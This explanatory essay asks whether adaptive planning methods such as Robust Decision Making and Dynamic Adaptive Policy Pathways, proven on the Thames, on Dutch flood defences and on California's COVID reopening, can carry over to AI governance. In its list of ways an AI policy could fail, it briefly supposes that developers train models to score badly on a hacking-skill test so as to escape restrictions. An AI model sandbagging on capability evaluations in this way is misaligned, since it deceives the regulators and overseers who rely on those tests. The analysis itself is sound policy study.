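# Can adaptive planning handle AI? Speed, sudden change, strategic rivals and irreversible mistakes

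## How adaptive planning works and what it assumes

Adaptive planning is a family of methods for making long-term decisions when the people involved cannot agree on a forecast. Planners test policies against many possible futures rather than looking for the best policy for the most likely one. They take fairly modest steps now, watch a handful of measurable quantities, and switch to a prepared alternative when one reaches an agreed value. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and at Dutch universities and water institutes developed the best-known versions from the 1990s onwards. Most applications are in water supply, flood defence and climate policy.

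Artificial intelligence (AI) seems an obvious next use for adaptive planning, because experts disagree about how fast AI systems will improve and how dangerous they will become, and a government that waits for the experts to agree may wait a long time. But adaptive planning's success with rivers may depend on features of rivers, which are easiest to identify by studying the cases where the method seems to work.

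### Risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer who sells fire cover has a good idea of how many houses will burn down in a year, though nobody knows which ones. The insurer and a customer could therefore agree on the odds of a fire. When people agree on the odds, a standard way to choose is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total. Economists call this kind of situation "risk".

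Under deep uncertainty, nobody can do that sum, or everybody who does it gets a different answer. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines it as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the best model of how actions lead to consequences or the likelihood of future events. Disagreement alone is enough, so if two experts hold firm but different probabilities and neither can persuade the other, the official they advise is deeply uncertain.

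A single problem can involve both risk and deep uncertainty. London's flood defences protect the centre of the city against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. That probability comes from statistics on past water levels, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring review by the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England. The average sea level in 2100 is uncertain in a different way, because it depends on emissions that governments have yet to decide on and on what happens to the Antarctic ice. London's planners at first took 4.2 metres as the worst plausible rise in extreme water levels by 2100, then cut it to 2.7 metres. Their central figure was 0.9 metres.

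The usual way to handle such a spread is to pick the best estimate and design for it, which Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act". They warn that the parties may fight over the estimate and never get to the decision, or accept it and build something that fails when the future turns out differently.

### Robust Decision Making

In Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method developed at RAND, the analyst starts with a proposed plan and looks for futures in which it fails. Lempert and colleagues describe a cycle of four steps, and one of their cases, a water plan in Southern California, illustrates each step.

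The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells water wholesale in a region that was turning from farmland into suburbs. Its 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, and did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND reviewed the plan with the agency's managers and constituents.

The first step is framing, in which the participants write down what they want, what they can do, what they do not know, and what model connects these things. The agency wanted to meet demand to 2030 at a tolerable cost. Its unknowns included the climate, the price of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology, and its own ability to hit its recycling and groundwater targets.

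The second step is simulation. RAND ran the plan through 200 cases, each based on different assumptions about the unknowns and none treated as the forecast. Such a set of simulated futures is called a scenario ensemble. For each case, the model calculated the cost of carrying out the plan plus that of any water shortages. The agency counted the plan as failing if the total was at least 20 percent above the best-estimate cost. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 cases.

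Analysts can use the ensemble to compare plans across the same 200 futures and to look for what the bad futures have in common. The count is not a 60 percent chance of failure, because the cases have no agreed probabilities and different ranges for the unknowns would have given a different count.

That search is the third step, which practitioners call scenario discovery. A statistical algorithm looks for the simplest description that covers most of the cases where the plan fails and few where it succeeds. Three of the six uncertain parameters turned out to matter. The plan would be expensive if precipitation fell by at least 10 percent, the share of it that seeps into the aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. Unless all three happened, the plan should do reasonably well. This replaced a general worry about the climate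 with a claim that people could check against rainfall measurements.

The fourth step is to weigh alternatives and repair the plan. RAND compared fixed 25-year schedules with adaptive ones. Under the adaptive schedules, the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if it exceeded a preset size. Making the 2005 plan adaptive, without changing what the agency did first, cut the failures from nearly 120 to about 30. The agency settled on an adaptive plan with some extra early work on recycling and on storing water from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25.

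This result makes the method attractive, but it needs two qualifications. First, a non-adaptive plan also did very well. It made all the near-term improvements at once, on a fixed schedule, and removed nearly all of the vulnerability. The agency didn't choose it because it was harder to carry out (RAND had no good cost data, so it ranked the plans by difficulty). Adaptivity was an easier alternative to doing a lot early. Second, the simulated agency checks the gap every five years and always acts when its rule requires it. The drop from 120 to 30 therefore measures the benefit of this kind of plan for an agency that actually follows it.

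A second case in the same publication shows how RDM deals with human behaviour that nobody can forecast. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks, and wanted to know whether the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 parameters and found that the answer depended mostly on two of them, the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and how generously a future Congress would compensate uninsured property owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the law would be costly, but they had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. At almost any other level of compensation, the law saved taxpayers money.

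RAND modeled how insurers and their customers would behave. It could not model Congress, so it varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would compensate from 0 to 100 percent. This is an honest way to handle ignorance about an actor, but it fixes the actor's behavior within each run, so the actor can't study the plan and look for a way around it.

### Regret

Counting failures needs a line between failure and success, and people may not agree on the line. A common alternative is regret: the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best policy would have achieved there. If results are costs, then

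regret of a policy in a future = its cost in that future − the lowest cost that any available policy has in that future.

Suppose a city can build a large barrier now or only raise its walls. The invented figures below show the cost of construction plus flood damage, in billions of pounds, with regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow sea-level rise | Middling rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
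| Build the barrier now | 6 (4) | 6 (2) | 7 (0) | 4 |
| Only raise the walls | 2 (0) | 4 (0) | 12 (5) | 5 |

In the slow future, the walls cost 2 and the barrier costs 6, so the barrier's regret is 4. In the fast future, the barrier costs 7 and the walls cost 12, so the walls' regret is 5. A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret builds the barrier. A planner who wants a regret below 1 in as many futures as possible raises the walls, which meet that test in two of the three futures. Both can correctly call their choice robust because they use different criteria.

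The two planners can also use the table to find out what they disagree about. Suppose the two milder futures are equally likely and the fast one has probability p. The barrier then has an expected regret of 3 × (1 − p), and the walls have one of 5 × p. These are equal at p = 3/8, so a planner should prefer the barrier if they think p is above 37.5 percent and the walls if they think it is below. The planners can therefore agree on what to build if they agree on which side of 37.5 percent p lies, even if they disagree on its exact value. RDM analysts do a larger version of this with their tradeoff plots.

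An adaptive policy would raise the walls, buy the land for a barrier, and build the barrier if the sea passes an agreed level. If this costs 2.5, 4.5 and 8 in the three futures, the regrets are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, far better than either row of the table. But the cost of 8 depends on the barrier being ready in time. If the city orders it too late, it pays for the walls, the land, the barrier and the flood damage, and would have done better to stick to the walls.

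Regret compares a policy only with the other policies on the list, which matters when the stakes are very high. In a future where every listed policy leads to an equally severe catastrophe, they all have zero regret. Analysts who care about the absolute size of a loss have to measure it separately.

### Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways

RDM is best at finding where a plan fails. Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP), the Dutch method, focuses more on what to do next and when. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, start from the idea that a planner should have a strategic vision, commit only to short-term actions, and set up a framework to guide later ones.

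The Netherlands has long planned with scenarios, but Kwakkel points out in *Supporting decision making under deep uncertainty* that the right date for building something depended on the scenario, so planners had to redo the timing for every new one. DAPP planners therefore identify the conditions under which a measure stops being good enough before they estimate when those conditions will occur. For example, a wall of a given height stops being good enough at a given sea level. That level is much less uncertain than the year the sea will reach it, if it is uncertain at all.

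The planner lists the possible actions and works out the conditions under which each would no longer meet its objectives. Haasnoot and her co-authors call the point at which those conditions occur the adaptation tipping point. The planner then estimates when each action will reach that point in each scenario, which gives the action a range of expiry dates. An action may also become possible or worthwhile only under certain conditions, and Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call this an opportunity tipping point.

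Planners then draw a map that looks like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at the action's tipping point, with transfer stations before the end where planners can switch to another line. The horizontal axis shows either time or the changing condition, and a route from left to right is a pathway. One pathway on an early map for London started with raising the smaller defences at 20 to 30 centimetres of sea-level rise, followed by turning the gates of the Thames Barrier beyond their normal closed position at 60 to 70 centimetres, and then rebuilding parts of the Barrier at 80 to 90 centimetres. Planners use the map mainly to see which early actions leave many later options open and which lead to a dead end.

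An adaptation tipping point is a limit of the policy, and the sea keeps rising in the same way after passing it. This is much easier to plan for than a lake that flips from clear to murky at some unknown level of pollution, because there the threshold is in the natural system itself.

Three more terms are central to any adaptive plan. A signpost is a quantity that planners monitor to learn whether the plan still works. A trigger is the value of the signpost at which a prepared change of plan begins. Lead time is the time from when the signpost reaches the trigger to when the response takes effect, including the time needed to notice, decide and act. The trigger must be set short of the tipping point by at least the amount the signpost will change during the lead time.

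### London's plan, from the first study to the first changed deadline

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London, in use since 1982. Its designers meant it to last 60 years under the climate assumptions of the early 1970s, according to GIZ (2024), Germany's agency for international development. GIZ also puts the lead time for a major change to the Thames defences at 20 to 30 years, so planning for the Barrier's replacement had to begin when it was barely 20 years old.

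The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) came out of a project that the Agency set up in 2002, which included six years of studies and a public consultation in 2009. Luckily, the studies found that the existing system had more capacity than anyone had thought. Under the official climate guidance at the time, London would not need a new arrangement until 2070. The city therefore had advantages that not every planner has. It had time and cheap interim measures, such as maintaining and raising walls.

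The plan has ten indicators, including sea level, extreme water levels, the condition of the defences and the operation of the Barrier. The Environment Agency reviews the indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The required wall heights are fixed, but the dates for raising the walls can change.

Barrier closures are the best signpost to follow in detail. Upstream of the Barrier, walls keep out ordinary high tides, and the gates close only when a tide would come over the top, which will happen more often as the sea rises. Each closure reduces the time available for maintenance and obstructs ships, and the Agency has set the limit for reliable operation at an average of 50 closures a year. Before the average reaches that tipping point, the upstream walls must be raised, by about 50 centimetres in some places, so that the gates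 can stay open on more tides. Work on the walls therefore has to start long before closures average 50 a year.

Someone watching only this signpost would have seen no reason for London to hurry. The Environment Agency reported in its 2021 review that, by mid-2020, the Barrier had closed more than ten times in only three of its years of operation: 24 times in 2000–01, 20 times in 2002–03, and 50 times in 2013–14. Only one winter had reached the limit, after which the number of closures fell, and there was no statistically significant upward trend.

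Nevertheless, the Environment Agency announced in April 2023, in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, that it had moved the deadline for the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. One reason was that tide gauges at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, showed the sea rising by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911. The Agency had also decided to plan for the highest of the new national projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and to use a higher estimate of present-day spring tides. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a new model that simulates many possible futures for the Barrier, with tidal cycles, storm surges, river flow and forecasting errors, and gives a range for the number of closures. Closures bunch together at the peaks of tidal cycles that last several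 years, and allowing for those peaks helped to bring the date forward.

So the first big correction in a plan famous for its monitoring came from a simulation and a decision to be more cautious, with almost no contribution from the closure record. This was possible because the physics of tides is well known and the model could project changes before they appeared in the data. The correction can fairly be counted as a success for adaptive planning, but it depended on foresight as much as on monitoring.

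The episode also shows roughly how long "noticing and deciding" takes. The sea-level data in the review ended in 2018. The review appeared in February 2021, and the new deadlines followed in April 2023, a year later than the Agency had intended. About five years passed between the last measurement and the changed plan, not counting any construction. London has time for this because its deadline is in 2050.

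The other changes of 2023 had more to do with planning time than with the sea. The deadline for having a replacement or upgrade for the Barrier in operation is still 2070, but the Agency now wants to choose it by 2040 instead of 2050, which leaves 30 years rather than 20 for planning, approval and construction. For the walls downstream, the deadline stayed at 2040, but the Agency raised its estimate of the planning time from 5 years to between 10 and 15, so planning has to start earlier. Before 2012, new information on costs and lead-in times had already led the planners to shorten the plan's middle period from 35 years to 15 so that work on the final stage could start sooner.

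Keeping the choice open also costs money. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven long-term options, four of which have nearly the same balance of costs and benefits. Some need a site downstream, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. Until the Agency chooses, it needs the right to the land for all of them, and it has marked out areas of interest of 4 and 7 square kilometres. Waiting is worthwhile only if the option value, which is the value of postponing a choice until more is known, exceeds the cost of holding land that London may never use.

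### Five assumptions

The stress test in RDM can handle almost anything a modeller can simulate, including sudden jumps and clever opponents. But the remedy, which is to watch first and switch later, works only under certain conditions. In the water and flood cases, it relies on five assumptions, each of which evidence could show to be false.

1. Change is slow relative to lead time. Even on the fastest path that planners take seriously, the signpost needs longer to get from the trigger to the tipping point than people need to notice, decide and build. To test this, estimate the two durations and compare them. At its recent pace the sea at Southend rises about 11 centimetres in 30 years, although a faster rise would change the comparison.

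2. Warning precedes the threshold. Some quantity that people can measure moves clearly out of its normal range before the threshold, and early enough to serve as a trigger. The history of similar thresholds shows whether this happened before. The quantity must also stand out from the noise, which London's closure numbers did not; the tide gauges did better.

3. The system does not react to the plan. Whatever planners adopt and publish, the thing they are planning for goes on as it would have done. The test is to compare behaviour before and after the announcement, or between places with and without the plan. The North Sea passes. People are less certain to: the number of homes in the area of the Thames plan grew from 500,000 to 586,000 in about a decade, and one declared purpose of the 2012 plan was to reassure planners and investors.

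4. Errors can be corrected. If planners act too early, too late or in the wrong way, they can put it right at a cost that they can bear. To check, go through the plan step by step and ask what it would take to go back. London expects to need a barrier with two sets of gates by 2120, and it can add the second set to a barrier that it built with one. It cannot undo the drownings in a flood, so the plan has to make its mistakes on the side of walls that turn out higher than necessary.

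5. Someone has the authority to carry out the switch. Once the signpost reaches the trigger, a known body can start the prepared response, pay for it and hold to it against those who lose by it. Laws and budgets settle part of this, and the record of earlier triggers settles the rest. On the Thames the answer varies from one stretch of the bank to the next. The Agency is responsible for only 12 percent of the fixed defences, or 39 percent by length. In London an Act of 1879 allows it to repair a neglected wall and send the owner the bill, whereas further out it has no express power to make an owner do maintenance. There are losers as well. The Barrier now also closes to spare parts of west London from river floods, and the Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* warns that it cannot go on doing so and remain reliable enough for its original purpose. The 2012 plan would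 end those closures by 2035, and until then the Agency has to find other protection for the people who live there.

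## The case for using these methods on AI, and what has been tried

The argument for carrying adaptive planning over from rivers to AI is short:

1. Experts do not agree on how AI will develop or how much harm it will do.
2. A plan built on a single forecast fails when the forecast is wrong.
3. Adaptive methods do not need an agreed forecast.
4. Therefore governments should use adaptive methods for AI.

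The premises are largely true, but the conclusion also requires the five assumptions that served planners well on the Thames, and these are missing from the argument.

### The premises

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has drawn up scenarios for AI up to 2030, ranging from a plateau to accelerating progress. According to Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, the OECD gives them no probabilities and considers the evidence too weak to rule any of them out. *Radical Optionality*, a work on AI governance, describes the problem as one of "extreme uncertainty", partly because AI systems may have capabilities that their creators do not know about at first. Many forecasters make numerical predictions about AI, and some may prove right, but officials have no agreed way to tell which.

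The worst outcomes are the hardest to put numbers on. The legal scholar Daniel Farber points out that runaway AI, like a climate tipping point, may have no precedent from which to estimate its likelihood. He warns that officials could seriously skew a cost-benefit analysis by leaving such outcomes out. A method is therefore attractive if it can test a policy against a catastrophe without requiring people to agree first on how likely the catastrophe is.

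The European Union's AI Act shows what can happen to a plan based on one picture of the technology. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems into tiers by risk. Then foundation models took off. These are the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and other companies can build them into almost anything. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) recounts that they did not fit the tiers, because by themselves they only make other applications possible. Legislators had to add provisions for them halfway through the process. Reuel and Undheim think that if foundation models had taken off after the Act was enacted, it might have been largely ineffective for them. That is a guess, and the ordinary legislative process did catch the problem, but the timing was lucky.

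Older regulation provides better evidence. *Evidence-First Regulation* (Wegener, 2026) cites a review of thirteen US Environmental Protection Agency rules. For nearly 70 percent of them, firms complied differently from how the agency had anticipated. This supports the premise about forecasts but raises a problem for the conclusion, because the forecasts went wrong when the regulated firms chose their own responses, which rivers don't do.

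A plan with enough margin can survive a wrong forecast, as the fixed schedule of early improvements did in the Southern California water case. Unreliable forecasts are a reason to want a robust plan, but monitoring conditions and changing course is only one way to make a plan robust.

Adaptive methods don't need an agreed forecast, but they do need agreement on other things. In RDM, these include the ranges of the unknowns and what counts as success. If people also disagree about the model, the analyst can run several rival models, but somebody has to write each one.

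An adaptive plan also needs a trigger, and people who disagreed about the forecast may then disagree about where to set it. Those who expect AI to be dangerous soon will want a low trigger, and those who think the danger is remote will want one so high that the plan never leaves its first stage.

### What the argument leaves out

Suppose a government announces that any AI model scoring above 50 percent on a test of hacking skill must stay on secured servers. It has no idea when a model will reach that score and doesn't need one, so the argument above applies in full. Here are some ways in which the plan could fail anyway:

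- Officials need a year to issue the detailed order, and scores go from 50 to 90 percent in six months.
- One model scores 20 percent and its successor scores 90, with nothing in between.
- Developers who know the rule train their models to do badly on the test.
- A company has already published the model for anyone to download, and nobody can collect the copies.
- The minister who has to sign the order refuses, because the company is a large employer.

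Each of these breaks one of the five assumptions while leaving the premises intact.

A defender of the argument could reply, often correctly, that a plan based on a forecast would have done no better. But an adaptive plan that switches too late can do worse than one that never switches, as with the city that orders its barrier too late. Governments can also take strong action early without betting on any forecast, though this wastes more if the danger never comes. The premises support not relying on one forecast, but they don't settle whether to watch and switch or to do a lot now. The answer may differ from one AI risk to another.

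### Two proposals for modelling AI policy

In August 2023, *Rebooting AI Governance* proposed using deep-uncertainty methods in AI governance. The article appeared on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. It is the second half of a two-part series, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, intended for AI governance researchers who want computational tools.

The author would start with an agent-based model, a simulation of many actors who each follow their own rules. Here the actors would be governments, AI companies, civil society groups and users.

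The analyst would then stress-test policies on the model, as in RDM. For each future in which those policies did badly, an evolutionary algorithm would search for better policies. Such an algorithm starts with a set of candidates, keeps each one that no other candidate beats on one goal without doing worse on another, combines and alters those it kept, and repeats. It produces a set of policies that make different tradeoffs between the goals. Finally, the analyst would test all these policies on a much larger set of futures, often tens of thousands, because a policy tailored to one bad future may do poorly in others.

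This design has an advantage over RAND's study of terrorism insurance, which fixed the behaviour of Congress within each run. Simulated AI companies could respond to a regulation, and the author lists their responses among the things to model. But they could respond only in ways the modeller had written into the rules, so a really new evasion would still come as a surprise. The author also advises against using standard economic models that assume perfect foresight and markets in equilibrium, since neither assumption fits a rapid AI takeoff.

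The article presents only a design, with no working model or results. It outlines two examples, one on the fairness of AI systems across demographic groups and one on existential risk, and the author calls them very rough and preliminary.

A project proposal posted on the same forum in 2026 is more practical but has got no further. Its author wants someone to build an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures, and preferably to set up a consultancy that adapts the model for think tanks. The think tanks would learn where their strategies fail, choose signposts, and prepare responses they could use within a day of a trigger. For example, if China laid siege to Taiwan, a think tank might have two days to bring a prepared policy to the right American officials, and would need to know them already.

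The author acknowledges three weaknesses. Where everyone has a reason to keep information secret, a signpost may move only when it is already time to act, leaving no time to prepare. AI companies could run the open-source model, predict what the think tanks will do, and reach the officials first. And if all the think tanks use versions of the same model, they may all make the same mistakes. The first problem is a failure of warning and the second breaks the assumption that nobody reacts to the plan, so both are central to whether the method transfers to AI.

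As far as the public record shows, nobody had completed an RDM or DAPP study of an AI policy, with a working model and results, by October 2026. A government or company may have done one privately.

The 2026 proposal predicts no major hurdles, because the method is well tested and only the field is new. That seems too optimistic. The software exists, but AI is harder to model than the Californian water agency's problem, which could be described as a balance of supply, demand and cost, with a clear threshold for failure. Nobody has an accepted account of how a safety rule changes what AI developers do, how that changes what their systems can do, and how much harm results.

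Even a crude study might be useful. RAND had no good model of Congress either, but its insurance study showed which unknowns mattered most. A study of AI testing rules might find that the speed of progress matters less than whether the regulator learns about a new model before its release. If so, the regulator would know which powers to ask for first.

### Adaptive rules without a simulation

Lawyers and public administration scholars mostly skip the simulations and instead ask how to write rules that officials can revise. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, define adaptive regulation as a process that enables learning and changes to a policy over time, informed by data collection and analysis. This is looser than an adaptive plan, because a regulator can meet the definition without saying what would make it change the policy or what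 it would do then.

The AI Act is adaptive in this looser sense. According to *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, it is reviewed every year for prohibited and high-risk uses and every four years for governance. The Act also mentions developments, such as technological change, that might call for a revision. These are something like signposts, but the Act has no triggers, because it leaves the Commission to judge whether a revision is needed.

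Reuel and Undheim want more than this. They take the idea of adaptive governance from environmental policy and describe it as fast, dynamic and open to many actors, in contrast to traditional governance, which they describe as slow, static and limited to a few. They treat speed as part of the definition, but legislators and agencies would have to achieve it. They acknowledge that their approach could lead to insufficient oversight, uncertainty for companies, and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. Capture is a serious worry for AI because, as they also note, most of the expertise is inside companies with interests of their own. Adaptive rules may add to the risk, since rules that officials can easily tighten are usually also easy to loosen.

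Xavier comes closer to an adaptive plan. He proposes a framework for ministries, courts and other public bodies, meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. The bodies would track what AI systems can do and classify each use by its risk, including how easily they could reverse an error. They would also set "if-then" triggers in advance, so that certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension. Safeguards would overlap in case one failed, and staff would redesign their work around the new system. The bodies would review these arrangements every three or six months.

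He gives no values for the triggers and says he has not tested the framework. It is also aimed at a relatively easy case, since a public office can usually switch off a system it has bought and has the authority to do so. It is much harder for a government to restrain the company that makes the system.

Wegener thinks that American agencies put too much work into predicting the effects of their rules and too little into finding out what the effects were. He would have them separate what they can estimate now, what they can learn only after a rule takes effect, and what is a value judgment that no data will settle. They would publish the rule with a plan for learning what they can't yet estimate, and schedule dates for comparing the results with their original assumptions. He works through the example of a hypothetical rule on audits of high-risk AI systems. The reviews are not binding, however,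 so an agency could learn that its rule was failing and leave it unchanged.

### From climate policy to AI

The law professors Arden Rowell, of the University of Illinois, and Jonathan Wiener, of Duke University, recommend adaptive regulation and also identify where it needs additions. Their paper appeared in September 2026 in *The Next Frontier*, the same series as Wegener's, from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. In February, Wiener (2026) was still listing the paper under a title that referred to "strategic actors" and to AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Wiener helped negotiate the United Nations climate convention as a government lawyer, and the two had already looked to climate policy for lessons about AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025).

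Rowell and Wiener (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, start from four features that emerging technologies often have: regulators know little about them at first, the technologies keep changing, their effects may be extremely good or bad, and regulation may provoke reactions.

Adaptive regulation is their default because it deals with ignorance and change. The regulator periodically reviews how a rule has worked and updates it as information comes in. This is probably right for much of AI policy. If a rule on software that screens loan applications turns out badly, the regulator can learn this from complaints and statistics and amend the rule.

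Regulators who learn from experience need additional methods for extreme risks, because they have no experience of a first catastrophe. Rowell and Wiener recommend that regulators first specify the tail, meaning the extreme outcome at issue, and then explore strategies for dealing with it, such as scenario-based planning, which helps people imagine the outcome before it happens. Regulators could use a scenario to work out what to look for, but they would still need a signpost, meaning something measurable that changes early enough for them to respond.

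They call risks "reactive" when a technology or its operators may react to regulation, for example through circumvention or backlash. For these risks, they want regulators to combine mitigation with adaptation, as climate policy uses those terms. Mitigation means preventing the harm, for example by cutting emissions. Adaptation means coping with the harm, for example by building higher flood walls, and does not refer to revising a plan. A government might try to stop developers from releasing a model that writes effective malware, and also help hospitals secure their computers. If a developer gets around the release rule, the hospitals' added security still does some good, but adaptation helps only with harms that people can survive.

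The phrase "technologies or their operators" covers the possibility that a regulated technology will itself respond to the rules, which flood planners never had to consider.

AI plausibly has all four features, so planning for its gravest risks has to rely heavily on the additions and less on the default. Neither the additions nor the default makes officials any faster. With frequent reviews, a rule is reconsidered sooner, but the agency must still agree on a change, get it adopted and enforce it. The AI Act took almost three years from proposal to approval, and the approved text allowed another 6 to 36 months before its provisions applied.

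## When change outruns the response

A law that takes three years is too slow only if something important happens in those three years. At the recent pace, the sea level on the Thames rises about a centimetre in that time. Whether the first of the five assumptions holds therefore depends on how far the signpost moves during the lead time.

### How early a trigger has to be

Suppose a quantity becomes dangerous at some critical level, and a response takes L months from the trigger. If the quantity doubles every T months, it doubles L/T times while officials are still preparing, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T). To be no higher than the critical level at the end, it must start at or below

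trigger = critical level × 2^(−L/T).

For a response that takes two years, the formula gives these triggers:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Trigger, as a share of the critical level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 1/11 |
| 4 months | 6 | 1/64 |
| 3 months | 8 | 1/256 |

Sea-level rise is easier to plan for because it doesn't keep doubling. If the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year and a new defence takes 20 years to build, planners have to set the trigger 200 millimetres below the limit. If the limit is a metre above today's level, they can wait until the sea has risen four fifths of the way, and by then the rise will be obvious. But if a quantity doubles every four months and a regulator needs two years to respond, the regulator has to act while the quantity is below 2 percent of the dangerous level, and there may be no harm to point to yet.

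Mistakes about speed also do more damage when growth is exponential. Suppose officials set their trigger to give themselves 24 months to respond, assuming a doubling time of seven months. If the true doubling time is four months, they have only 24 × 4/7 months, or just under 14. The response arrives ten months late, when the quantity is about six times the critical level. If planners underestimate how fast the sea is rising by the same proportion, they lose the same share of their time, but the water is only 150 millimetres over the limit when the response arrives.

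When growth is exponential and the response is slow, officials need an agreed forecast of the doubling time to set the trigger, even though adaptive planning was supposed to work without one. The forecast matters less when the response is faster. If the response takes ten days, officials should set the trigger at about 97 percent of the critical level for a doubling time of seven months and at about 94 percent for four months, so people who disagree about the pace of progress could still agree on the trigger.

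These sums assume smooth growth, and a sudden jump could leave no time at all.

### A faster sea in the Netherlands

The Dutch adaptive plan for the coast, the Delta Programme, assumes that the sea will rise by between 35 centimetres and 1 metre by 2100. In 2020 Haasnoot, one of the developers of DAPP, and other Dutch researchers tested the plan against a much faster rise, using projections in which the Antarctic ice sheet breaks up quickly. The median rise by 2100 in these projections was 1.1 metres with moderate emissions and almost 2 metres with high ones. Scientists disagree about how likely this is, so the researchers treated the projections as what-if cases. They worked out the adaptation tipping point for each part of the Dutch defences and when each projection would reach it. Some of these tipping points were rates of rise rather than sea levels.

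Until about 2050, projections of fast sea-level rise hardly differ from the ordinary ones. After that, the time available to respond shrinks quickly. A measure designed for half a metre of sea-level rise might last 10 years instead of 65, but a storm surge barrier takes 20 to 40 years to plan and build, so the Dutch might have to start preparing the next defence before they had finished the last one. Another published projection of the ice loss gives lifetimes after 2050 of roughly 25 to 35 years rather than 10 to 20, which still leaves little time to plan and build a barrier.

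The Maeslant Barrier, which protects Rotterdam, now closes about once every 15 years. If the Dutch replace it when it has to close more than once a year, they will need the replacement by about 2075 at the earliest under the official scenarios for sea-level rise, and by about 2060 under the fast scenario. Planning and construction take around 30 years, so in the fast scenario they would have to decide by about 2030, when they may well not know which scenario they are in.

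The same barrier would close about 3 times a year after a sea-level rise of 1 metre and about 30 times a year after 1.5 metres. A slow, steady cause can therefore make a signpost rise sharply, and planners get more warning from watching the sea level than from watching the closures.

In this test, a faster rise changed which actions made sense, whereas the developers of DAPP had originally expected it to change only the dates on their maps. When a measure will last only a few years, it can be better to skip it and go straight to a much larger one, or to use measures that engineers can adjust from year to year. The Dutch already use an adjustable measure on their beaches, where they add about 12 million cubic metres of sand a year. But at the highest rates in the study they would need 20 times as much, and nobody knows whether the North Sea has enough usable sand.

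Lead time also depends on how people react to a warning. In *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts*, Hermans, de Winter and colleagues (2025) recommend studying both whether useful early warning signals exist and how Dutch institutions and society would respond to them.

### The price of acting early

If officials can't respond faster, they can set the trigger lower, but a lower trigger is more likely to go off when the danger never arrives. Suppose that after each doubling, growth has a 90 percent chance of continuing through another doubling and otherwise stops for good. A trigger set 3.4 doublings below the critical level is then a false alarm about 30 percent of the times it goes off. The figure rises to 47 percent at six doublings and 57 percent at eight.

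The 90 percent figure is invented, and a high rate of false alarms can be acceptable when the disaster would do far more harm than the response. But officials who twice impose expensive restrictions that prove unnecessary may not be able to impose them a third time.

*Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study, measured a tradeoff of this kind for COVID-19 restrictions. It used RDM to test 78 plans in 20,000 futures. The futures differed in factors including how contagious new variants were, how well vaccines prevented transmission, how many people accepted vaccination and how long immunity lasted. Under each plan, restrictions rose through six levels as infections rose, and a number called the level of caution determined how quickly. At a caution of 24, the strictest level began when about 0.02 percent of the population was infected, compared with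 1 percent at a caution of 0.5. California's rule at the time corresponded to a caution of about 5.

The researchers calculated each plan's regret in every future, separately for deaths and days of restrictions. The table shows the level that each plan's regret did not exceed in three quarters of the futures.

| Plan | Regret in deaths per 100,000 people | Regret in days of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
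| Caution fixed at 24 | 0 | 252 |
| Caution fixed at 12 | 4 | 247 |
| Caution fixed at 6 | 12 | 238 |
| Caution fixed at 1.5 | 50 | 161 |
| Caution fixed at 0.5 | 93 | 73 |
| Caution of 24, cut to a tenth on 4 July 2021 | 9 | 213 |

Among the fixed plans, more caution meant fewer deaths but more days of restrictions. The gains shrank as caution increased, with the step from 0.5 to 1.5 saving far more lives than the step from 12 to 24.

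The plan in the last row starts very strict and relaxes later. It does better on both measures than the researchers' baseline, a fixed caution of 6. Nearly every fixed plan, except the very strictest and the most relaxed, did worse on both measures than at least one changing plan. The researchers attribute this to vaccination. California vaccinated the most vulnerable people first, so an infection late in 2021 was less likely to kill than one in January, and the same number of infections justified fewer restrictions. Relaxing worked badly when the plan started out less strict. A plan that began with a caution of 6 and halved it on 10 March saved 27 days compared with the baseline but doubled the regret in deaths.

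California eventually moved towards the approach that did better in the simulations. It adopted fixed thresholds in August 2020 and tied them to vaccination in March 2021 (Nascimento de Lima, Vardavas and colleagues, 2022, *Reopening Under Uncertainty*).

The simulated Californians don't become more careful of their own accord when infections rise, a gap that matters for anyone applying the result elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that such voluntary caution could produce further waves and might even dominate the model.

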